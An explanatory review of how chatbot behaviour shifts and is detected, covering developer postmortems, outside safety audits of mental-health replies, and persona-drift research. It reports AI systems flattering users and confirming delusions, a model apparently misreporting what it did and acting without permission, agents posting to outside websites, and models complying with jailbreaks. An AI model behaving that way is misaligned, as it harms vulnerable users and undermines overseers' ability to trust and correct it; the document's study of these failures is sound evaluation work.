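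A later paper, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), argues that most tests start from a case someone has already organised, whereas patients often do not know which facts matter. Doctors learn those facts by asking questions, so the paper proposes grading chatbots on whether they ask the key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plans. It also cites tests from 2026 in which public chatbots still gave unsafe answers to patients' questions. Those tests assessed the answers, so they do not show whether users of newer chatbots have become better at spotting bad ones.

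### Telling good advice from bad

In the Oxford trial, users had to describe the problem as well as judge the answer. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested only the judging in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 medical questions from a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI answers. Lay readers then saw a mix of accurate AI answers, less accurate ones and the doctors' own.

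In an experiment, 96 readers judged 95% of the accurate AI answers to be valid, along with 87% of the less accurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. If half of the AI answers a person reads are accurate, these figures imply that an answer the person accepts as valid has a 52% chance of being accurate, barely above the 50% chance before reading it. The readers were also about as willing to follow the less accurate advice as the accurate advice.

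The gap between good and bad answers may have been smaller than those labels suggest. For example, an answer counted as less accurate if one physician judged it accurate and three answered "maybe". The physicians who set the labels also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, rated the AI answers about as accurate as the doctors' answers. Part of the readers' apparent gullibility could therefore be due to the first group of physicians rating the answers too harshly.

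*But it sounded confident*, another study of medical advice from chatbots, found more variation. Participants largely agreed with accurate advice. They were very sceptical of inaccurate advice in some scenarios, but in others many accepted it. People therefore seem to catch some errors and miss others, and someone who catches one may not know how many they have missed.

### Does a correct opening lower the reader's guard?

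Restrepo and colleagues argue that a run of correct output makes a later error more dangerous, because it builds users' trust just before the error. A lawyer who finds the first few paragraphs accurate may stop checking the rest.

Readers do this because they treat the beginning of a text as a sample of the whole, which is sensible if errors are scattered at random. In the Arizona brief, 12 of the 19 citations were bad, so checking three at random would have exposed at least one bad citation about 96% of the time. But if the seven sound citations had all come first, a reader could have checked seven in a row and found nothing wrong. If output tends to get worse as it goes on, a reader with limited time should check passages from throughout the text rather than just the beginning.

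The effect on trust is plausible, but Restrepo and colleagues only propose it, and their simulation has no readers. The medical experiments don't measure it either. Shekar and colleagues showed people single answers to single questions, and Bean and colleagues did not vary where in a conversation the errors appeared. The experiments found that people accept wrong advice, but this could happen even if the conversation didn't begin with correct answers, because the prose is fluent or because people trust the technology.

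Mata fits either explanation. The two genuine cases may have reassured Schwartz. But he also testified that he "just never thought it could be made up", and someone who believes that will trust a fake case whether or not genuine ones come before it. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving two groups the same text with the same error, near the beginning for one group and near the end for the other, and comparing how many readers in each group catch it. Tiredness could also make readers miss the late error, so a third group should see it after an opening that contains an obvious mistake. If that group caught the late error more often than the group with the flawless opening, the correct opening would be at least part of the reason people miss it.

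## Developers' own reports of unexpected changes

In most of the cases that developers have described in public, users complained before the developer understood what was wrong, even though a developer should be better placed than its users to notice a behavioural shift. The developer can compare millions of conversations, and it knows what it changed and when.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

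On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of replies that supported delusions and destructive ideas.

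The cause seems to lie in the part of post-training where OpenAI scores the model's answers and trains it to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

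A made-up example shows how a modest change in the weights can reverse what training favours. Suppose that

score = w × main signal + (1 − w) × user approval,

and that a candid answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With w at 0.7 the candid answer wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. With w at 0.6 the flattering one wins, by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI's actual reward has more parts than this, and its account gives no weights.

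The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

The combined model also scored well on OpenAI's test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though some covered questions about suicide and health. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

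OpenAI finished releasing the ChatGPT update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first, and that by then people were mocking the replies on social media. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

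GPT-4o was still unsafe after OpenAI restored the old version. Allan Brooks began his conversation with it about pi in May, after the rollback, so the April update cannot have led him to believe he had broken encryption.

### Faults outside the model

A chatbot's answers can also get worse without any retraining of the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how this happened to Claude in August and September 2025. From 5 August, Anthropic's software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic then made the error far more common, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting also occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Another fault, in the step that picks the next token, sometimes excluded the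 most probable token.

No one could have predicted the token-picking failures by studying only the model. In theory, greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gets the same reply every time. In December 2024, however, Anthropic found that its system occasionally dropped that token even at a temperature of zero. Engineers patched this, then removed the patch in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault, and the same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

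Users complained from early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints and did not start investigating until late that month. It deployed a fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and announced on 12 September in its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. The company's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

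xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a faster and much more public failure in July 2025. Its chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok in its published instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. Late on 7 July the company changed some of the code behind Grok. By xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, this accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", a name that spread quickly across X, according to eWeek. xAI disabled the bot after the change had been live for 16 hours. Users probably noticed first, since the replies were public.

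The old instructions may be only part of the explanation. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Three days later he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post). These accounts are compatible if the instructions brought out a tendency the model had learned in training, but then removing the instructions would leave that tendency in place.

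The episode also led to another in Grok 4, the next version. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no surname, so when someone asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. A test run before 7 July could not have revealed this, because the meme did not exist yet.

### Claude Code and the goblins

The best-documented case of 2026 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three separate changes. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, so Anthropic expected some decline but misjudged what users would accept. It reversed the change on 7 April.

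A bug introduced on 26 March caused something closer to a shift within a conversation. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in its input, so that later replies can build on it. The new software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but it did so again at every later turn and kept only the latest block. The model became forgetful and repetitive. Anyone who knew about the bug could have predicted at which turn a session would begin to deteriorate, but someone reading only the messages probably could not.

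The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for engineers to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, after 15 days.

On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep most final answers under 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm in this. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests while removing lines of the prompt one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company said users had made the fixes possible by sending in specific examples. All of this concerned the quality of programming work, so it is evidence about how changes escape detection rather than about dangerous advice.

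After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175%, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI was checking complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the word a few times asked for it to be included. The company did not look for the cause until the habit grew with GPT-5.4, a few months later. It found that a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

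The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion when that personality was not in use. OpenAI suspects that later training spread the habit further, because the examples included text the model had written. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, and it acquired the same habit. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a tendency to confirm delusions could plausibly spread from one setting to another in the same way.

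### Long conversations and users in distress

Developers can test two versions of a model side by side, but a slow change over hundreds of messages is harder to examine. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. This is good evidence that such shifts happen, since the company can study its own product and had little to gain from the admission. But OpenAI didn't give a failure rate or say how long a conversation must be before the safeguards weaken, so the statement does little to help predict when a shift will occur.

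Later tests are more encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that new measures had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. A score of 95% cannot rise by 50%, so the May test was presumably harder. Without the starting score, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

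In the October post, OpenAI also estimates what share of users show signs of distress. The last column of the table applies these shares to the more than 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), assuming the shares had stayed the same.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week at 900 million users |
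|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts) | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

The groups overlap, so their shares cannot be added together. OpenAI did not revise the shares in its February or May 2026 updates. It had warned in October that they might change materially, because small differences in method greatly change estimates of something so rare. For example, if 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania and a detector wrongly flags another 0.01%, the estimate is twice the true share.

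These figures describe users, not the replies they received, so someone who mentions a suicide plan counts the same whether the chatbot's answer was good or dangerous. OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in actual use by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. But it didn't give the starting rates, so the number of people who receive bad replies remains unknown outside the company.

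### Could tests have caught the changes?

A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the GPT-4o problem. The change was large and affected ordinary conversations, and OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance. A bigger user trial might not have helped, because people liked the answers and that is what the trial would have measured.

The faults in Claude were a harder statistical problem. Suppose a tool completes 80% of its test tasks and a change reduces this to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

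7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

separate tasks for each version. With a few hundred, a drop of this size would often look like noise. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number.

Averages can also hide a change that affects only a few people. When Anthropic's software misdirected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, the overall rate of good answers could have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misdirected request had failed. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one person could get poor answers for a whole session while most others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

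OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a new version could mishandle all of them and barely change an overall quality score. A trial with 10,000 typical users would include about 15 people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, and some of them might give a harmful reply a thumbs-up. A developer has to test such conversations separately before release, with scripted users or by replaying real conversations.

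Users' reactions can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had language models search past conversations for users whose mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. In one of them, ChatGPT shifted from cautioning the user against asking someone for money to writing a polished request for a gift card. The method also found some failures that users seemed not to have noticed. It is less suited to detecting sycophancy, because a user who receives more and more praise may grow happier as the replies get worse.

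Tests have also stopped at least one bad release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for these details, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had written in its account of the GPT-4o update that it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block releases, so its practice seems to have changed. Even so, the tests detected the problems in a finished model and did not predict what training would do.

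Companies decide which of these episodes to describe. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites, and acknowledged this after independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. Eleven days later, the company published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports from the previous six months. A company has a strong reason to explain a failure that users are already complaining about, and much less reason to reveal one that its staff fixed quietly or that nobody else noticed. This may partly explain why so many published accounts begin with users' complaints.

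## Audits with scripted users, on older and newer models

Outside researchers can look for failures without waiting for a company to disclose them. In an audit, they send planned messages to a chatbot and grade the replies. Audits from 2025 and 2026 show that newer models still give harmful replies, though less often than older models in most comparisons. Most audits only count harmful replies, so it is harder to tell whether newer models still shift suddenly.

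Researchers have to grade each reply and record the order, because a count of good and bad replies doesn't show whether the good ones came first.

### Sixty prompts, twenty times each

The best-known count of harmful replies is in *Fake Friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that wants online safety laws to cover chatbots. CCDH researchers wrote 60 prompts about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and drugs and alcohol. They sent each prompt 20 times to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the programming interface that developers use instead of the ChatGPT app. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful, meaning they could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped to settle disagreements.

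The 1,200 replies are weaker evidence than a sample of that size would usually be. GPT-4o answered 24 of the 60 prompts safely every time, and the other 36 harmfully about 89% of the time on average. Repeating the prompts therefore added little, and the 53% mostly depends on which prompts CCDH chose. Counting the prompts as the sample, rather than the replies, raises the margin of error from 3 percentage points to about 11. The prompts also varied a lot. Many asked for plainly dangerous information, but one asked which foods are best for stress.

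These results look like a stable fault, not a sudden change. CCDH ran the model at a temperature of 1, which allows answers to vary randomly between tries, but they mostly stayed the same.

CCDH also tried the prompts in the app, in three conversations of up to two hours each, on accounts registered to invented 13-year-olds. Of the 60 prompts, 45 led to a harmful answer. At the API's average rate, a single try at each prompt would have produced about 32 harmful answers. CCDH suggests that hidden instructions in the app may make the model more compliant. The conversation may also have contributed, since most prompts came after a long exchange on the same subject, and in that case the model's behaviour really did shift. But the researchers also retried refused prompts with an excuse, such as that the request was for a presentation, and followed some of ChatGPT's own suggestions for what to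 ask next, which could also have raised the count. Sending each prompt unchanged in a new chat in the app would show how much the conversation mattered.

The first harmful answer came within 2 minutes in two of the conversations and within 20 minutes in the third. The researchers decided when to ask for what, so these times are of little use for telling when the chatbot's behaviour changed. A yes-or-no label also can't show that a reply was mixed. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that ChatGPT often gave helpful information too, such as a crisis hotline.

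### When the context makes an answer harmful

CCDH's *Killer Apps* (2026) tested ten chatbots with users who seemed to be planning a violent attack. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the prompts contained clues to the user's motives. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, with Perplexity at 100% and Meta AI at 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

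These percentages are also counts, but the test makes it less clear what a shift is. Many people have an innocent reason to ask for the layout of a public building, but the same answer is dangerous after a user has hinted at an attack. A chatbot that gives it both times has not changed its behaviour in the ordinary sense, yet its output has gone from desirable to undesirable because the situation changed. A safe chatbot would change its behaviour and refuse the second time. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU programme, notes that Claude refused after detecting violent intent.

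An audit that grades each reply without the earlier messages would miss this kind of failure. Grading only the last reply would catch it, but would not show whether the chatbot's behaviour had shifted or it had been giving bad answers all along.

### Was GPT-5 worse than GPT-4o?

In October 2025 CCDH compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 by sending 120 prompts to each. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%). Landymore took this as a clear decline.

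It is weak evidence of one. If the replies are two independent samples, then

z = (0.525 − 0.433) / √(0.479 × 0.521 × 2/120) ≈ 1.4,

where 0.479 is the harmful share of all 240 replies. Two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from GPT-5 being 3 percentage points better to its being 22 points worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, CCDH would have needed about 460 prompts per model.

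Both models received the same prompts, so a paired test would be more appropriate. Let b be the number of prompts on which only GPT-5 gave a harmful reply, and c the number on which only GPT-4o did. Then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The totals fix b − c at 11, but b + c could be anything from 11 to 115. If GPT-5 failed on every prompt that GPT-4o failed on, plus 11 more, z is 3.3 and the evidence of a decline is strong. If the two models never failed on the same prompt, z is only 1.0. Calculating the actual z requires both models' results for each prompt. Landymore describes several requests that GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 answered, but these examples count only towards b.

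CCDH found that GPT-4o gave harmful replies 53% of the time in *Fake Friend* but 43% of the time in October, a gap as large as the one between the two models. The prompts, the exact version of GPT-4o or the labelling may have changed in between.

Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in 9%, a difference much too large to be chance. An offer to continue isn't harmful in itself, but it could lead to longer conversations, in which OpenAI says its safeguards are less reliable. The two audits again disagree about GPT-4o, since at least a quarter of all its replies in *Fake Friend* suggested a follow-up.

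OpenAI replied that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through the API, without some of the app's protections, and that the results did not reflect an update from early October. Both points are fair, although many other companies' products use the model through the API.

### OpenAI's scores for the October update

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives test results for this update. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model. The addendum compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT. Each score is the share of replies in which an automated grader found no violation of OpenAI's rules.

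| Test set | 15 August | 3 October | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% |
| Self-harm, user's intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% |

These scores don't contradict CCDH's result, because CCDH compared GPT-4o with the original GPT-5, while OpenAI compared GPT-5 before and after the update and did not include GPT-4o. GPT-5 could have been no safer than GPT-4o at launch in August and much safer by October. The low August score on mental health at least shows that the original GPT-5 needed a lot of improvement in that area.

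The two largest gains probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favours any new version, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Suppose two versions each fail in 10% of sensitive conversations, independently of each other. If a developer builds a test from the older version's failures, the older version scores zero and the newer one 90%, although neither is safer. OpenAI also used the same written definitions of good and bad replies to train the model and to track the results, so it was partly measuring how well the model had learned the company's own standard.

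The self-harm tests are better evidence because they already existed when the August version came out. Failures on them fell by almost half, a substantial improvement, though less striking than the rise from 0.273 to 0.926. But after the update, the extremism score fell from 0.933 to 0.925, and the rate of invented answers on about 4,000 factual questions rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

It is also unclear how much these tests reveal about shifts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card*, the company's offline tests typically use very long conversations in which earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. This resembles the recovery test that Mehta and colleagues proposed after studying the logs of harmed users. A good score means the model can return to safe behaviour after a conversation has gone wrong. But because past models wrote the bad replies, the score does not measure how often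 the new model would have made the same mistakes had it been used from the start.

Comparing scores from different system cards also requires care. OpenAI said in the addendum that the new tests might change over time. In its later *GPT-5.5 Instant* card, OpenAI says it retests the latest versions of its earlier models, so a model's score can differ from the one published at its launch.

### Grading every turn

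*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit that followed the replies through each conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, each with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. The simulated user tried to draw out a concerning reply, but was not allowed to ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Running each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots gave 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

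Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), looking only at the reply and the message it answered. Average scores rose over the conversation, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four patterns: some stayed at low risk, some got worse gradually, some became concerning just after the first turn and stayed that way, and some got worse and then recovered. The groups are not sharply separated (0.32 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation), so they are better seen as convenient descriptions than as distinct types.

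The paper also allows a rough estimate of how many conversations went badly. In at least 482 of the 720 conversations (67%) with chatbots other than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a reply scored 7 or more and the conversation then continued. This happened in only 2 of the 90 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the 482 may have been bad from the first reply, and the count leaves out conversations that went wrong only at the end. The rate for ordinary users is surely much lower, because the simulated users were trying to cause failures.

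A rising score could mean that the chatbot's safeguards weakened, or only that the user's messages became harder to answer well. To test this, Weilnhammer and colleagues went back to the first reply that scored at least 7 and changed one message. In one experiment, they replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one and regenerated the reply. In another, they replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue.

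Both changes made the chatbot's next reply safer, but the calmer user message had about four times as large an effect relative to the variation between conversations. Much of the rise therefore seems to depend on what the user has just written. After the safer chatbot reply, scores were still about 0.4 points lower on the ten-point scale over the next five turns, with no clear sign that the benefit was fading. This fits the pattern in the logs of harmed users, where the chatbot's own earlier text also had the more lasting influence. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the logs, because the two branches of each conversation were identical up to the changed message.

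It still doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length. That would require sending the same message early in some conversations and late in others, after equally calm exchanges, and comparing the replies.

### How far clinicians agree about a single reply

Measuring a shift requires a reliable grade for each reply, but even doctors often disagree about what grade a reply deserves. Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 doctors to rate 375 exchanges from the audit. The correlation was 0.41 between two doctors' ratings of the same exchange, and 0.49 between a doctor's rating and the automated grader's. The automated grader therefore agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor did, but neither correlation is high. The doctors found the simulated users fairly realistic, and the researchers found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was being tested.

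Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had much less success in *DistressBench*, when they asked three clinicians to rate 492 chatbot replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe. The clinicians agreed barely more than they would have by chance (kappa of about 0.03), so the researchers withdrew their measure of how replies change from turn to turn. The same clinicians agreed far more (0.64) when they judged whether a final reply met specific criteria, such as giving the number of a crisis line.

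The difference between the two studies may come from the replies they used. Weilnhammer and colleagues chose exchanges from across the range, from safe to clearly harmful. Rein and colleagues used replies from four recent models, and most of those replies were probably acceptable in some respects and lacking in others. It is easier to agree that a very bad reply is worse than a good one than to agree on how to rank several mediocre ones. If this is the explanation, audits can detect large shifts fairly reliably, but small ones will be difficult to measure until clinicians have more specific criteria for each turn.

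### Older and newer versions in the same audit

Weilnhammer and colleagues also compared models within each of four companies. Newer versions generally scored better. For example, GPT-5 scored better than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored better than Claude Sonnet 3.7. xAI's Grok was the exception, and Grok 4 was the most concerning of all nine chatbots. Google's two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are a smaller and a larger model of the same generation, so comparing them provides little evidence about progress over time.

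The result for GPT-5 seems to conflict with CCDH's, although both groups used the API. This may be because CCDH asked for harmful information directly, while the simulated patients were not allowed to. Quinn notes that OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer it safely could, where an older model might have refused. Such a model could handle a distressed user better and still give a partial answer, with a warning, that CCDH would label as harmful.

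Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02 out of 10, and GPT-5 came second with 3.02. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, and a related Claude model graded the whole conversations. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test of Claude with GPT-5 as both user and grader, its score rose to 1.9. They conclude that using models from the same company does not explain Claude's lead. This is probably right, but they did not retest the other chatbots with GPT-5, and those scores might have risen too. They also report that models graded their own output more leniently than other models did.

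### Models from 2026

*DistressBench* covers 25 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. They also listed what a good reply should contain and gave each item a weight. Three language models decided by majority vote which items were present in the chatbot's last reply, and the score is the weighted share of those items.

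On *DistressBench*, the best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Models lost points mostly for incomplete help. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria about avoiding harmful suggestions, but only 46.0% of those about calming the user down. Models still give some harmful replies, but these are a small part of what the benchmark measures.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, its last reply left out at least one specific form of help that the clinicians had asked for. Rein and colleagues read 200 of these incomplete conversations and found that 94.5% included some route to human help, though often a general one when the case called for something specific. At that rate, about 2% of all fully recognised conversations would have offered no route at all. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health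 Crisis*, apparently reporting on this study for TIME, described a frequent failure to refer users to resources, which makes the problem sound worse than it was.

The models scored lower in conversations with several turns (68.5%) than in those with one (74.2%). The two groups consist of different conversations, so the gap may not reflect a shift. Those with several turns may be harder, or the clinicians may have required more of the models in them. Almost all the conversations with several turns also have just three user messages, far fewer than in the cases where people have come to serious harm.

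Of the 200 incomplete conversations, 120 had several turns. In 25 of those, the model had offered a way to get help earlier but left it out of its last reply. *DistressBench* counts this as a failure because a person in crisis may act on the latest message. It is less clear that this change within the conversation was for the worse, since a counsellor would not necessarily repeat a phone number in every sentence.

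The audit also shows that comparing versions by overall score can easily mislead. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, scored 69.4%, but Fable 5 often returned no text, which counted as zero. In the 668 conversations that both models answered, Fable 5.1 scored 72.6% and Fable 5 scored 74.9%. The newer version replied more often, but its replies met slightly fewer of the criteria.

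The blank replies seem to come from a filter outside the model, though Rein and colleagues could not determine who runs it. It blocked 34.2% of Fable 5's final replies in conversations with an escalating user, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide. An audit that treats every refusal as safe would have scored these blanks as safe. Most of the blanks began with the first reply, so they were not shifts. People who use Claude's own app may never encounter this filter.

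By contrast, Meta's newer version, Muse Spark 1.3, scored lower than version 1.2, at 84.9% to 88.4%. But version 1.2 writes very long replies, with a median of 747 words, and a longer reply is more likely to include each item. After a rough adjustment for length, the newer version is slightly ahead, at 78.9% to 77.7%. The adjustment may be too large, because a safety plan takes up space. Either way, neither pair shows a large improvement between versions.

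Rein and colleagues also published 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers put sustained pressure on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of them, most often flattery of a user in crisis. These conversations are closer in length to those in which people have been harmed, but they cover only one small model. The testers also labelled whole conversations rather than single replies, so the labels don't show whether the model started well or when it failed.

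The audit of 810 conversations therefore remains the best of these for measuring shifts, and its newest models date from 2025. *DistressBench* is more recent, but it does not include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. Better Internet for Kids reports that CCDH also plans to test ChatGPT 6. Another count of harmful replies would help show whether the newest ChatGPT handles direct requests better. If CCDH also graded the replies in order and repeated the same requests in new chats, it could test whether the conversation itself makes the answers worse.

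## Laboratory experiments on drift and flips

Audits of commercial chatbots leave it unclear whether the conversation itself makes the answers worse. Laboratory experiments can test this more directly, because the researcher controls what the model reads and can rerun a conversation with one thing changed. With an open model, the researcher can also record its internal activations at each turn and look for changes that do not yet show in the text.

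### How the Assistant Axis works

Lu and colleagues built a scale to measure persona drift, a model's slide out of its assistant character, in the open models Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion).

They began with a list of 275 characters, including a reviewer, a consultant, a ghost and a hive. Each model played each character under five different instructions and answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per character. A judging model marked how fully each answer took on the part, and the researchers dropped answers that didn't. They then averaged the residual stream at the model's middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers. The result is one vector per character, called a role vector. They also computed an average vector for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

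v = (average vector as itself) − (average of the role vectors).

The dot product of the model's current vector with v gives that vector's position on the axis. A high value means the internal state resembles the ordinary assistant, and a low value means it resembles a character in a play.

One could compute such a difference for any two sets of answers, so this one needs independent support. A standard method for finding the direction in which the role vectors vary most produced a similar axis in all three models (a cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction). Pushing the internal state along the axis also changed behaviour. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally still introduced itself as a language model, but when pushed away from the assistant end, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Pushing the models towards the assistant end made them less likely to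 comply with jailbreaks.

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing, but drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of the AI's own nature. This happened in all three models with each of three simulated users, none of which had been told to attack the model.

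The published curves decline fairly smoothly, but they are averages over many conversations. If every conversation fell from 10 to 0 in a single turn, and these drops were spread evenly from the second turn to the fifteenth, the average would still decline in a straight line. The curves therefore show that drift happens in certain kinds of conversation, but not that it is gradual in any one of them.

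### What a position on the axis predicts

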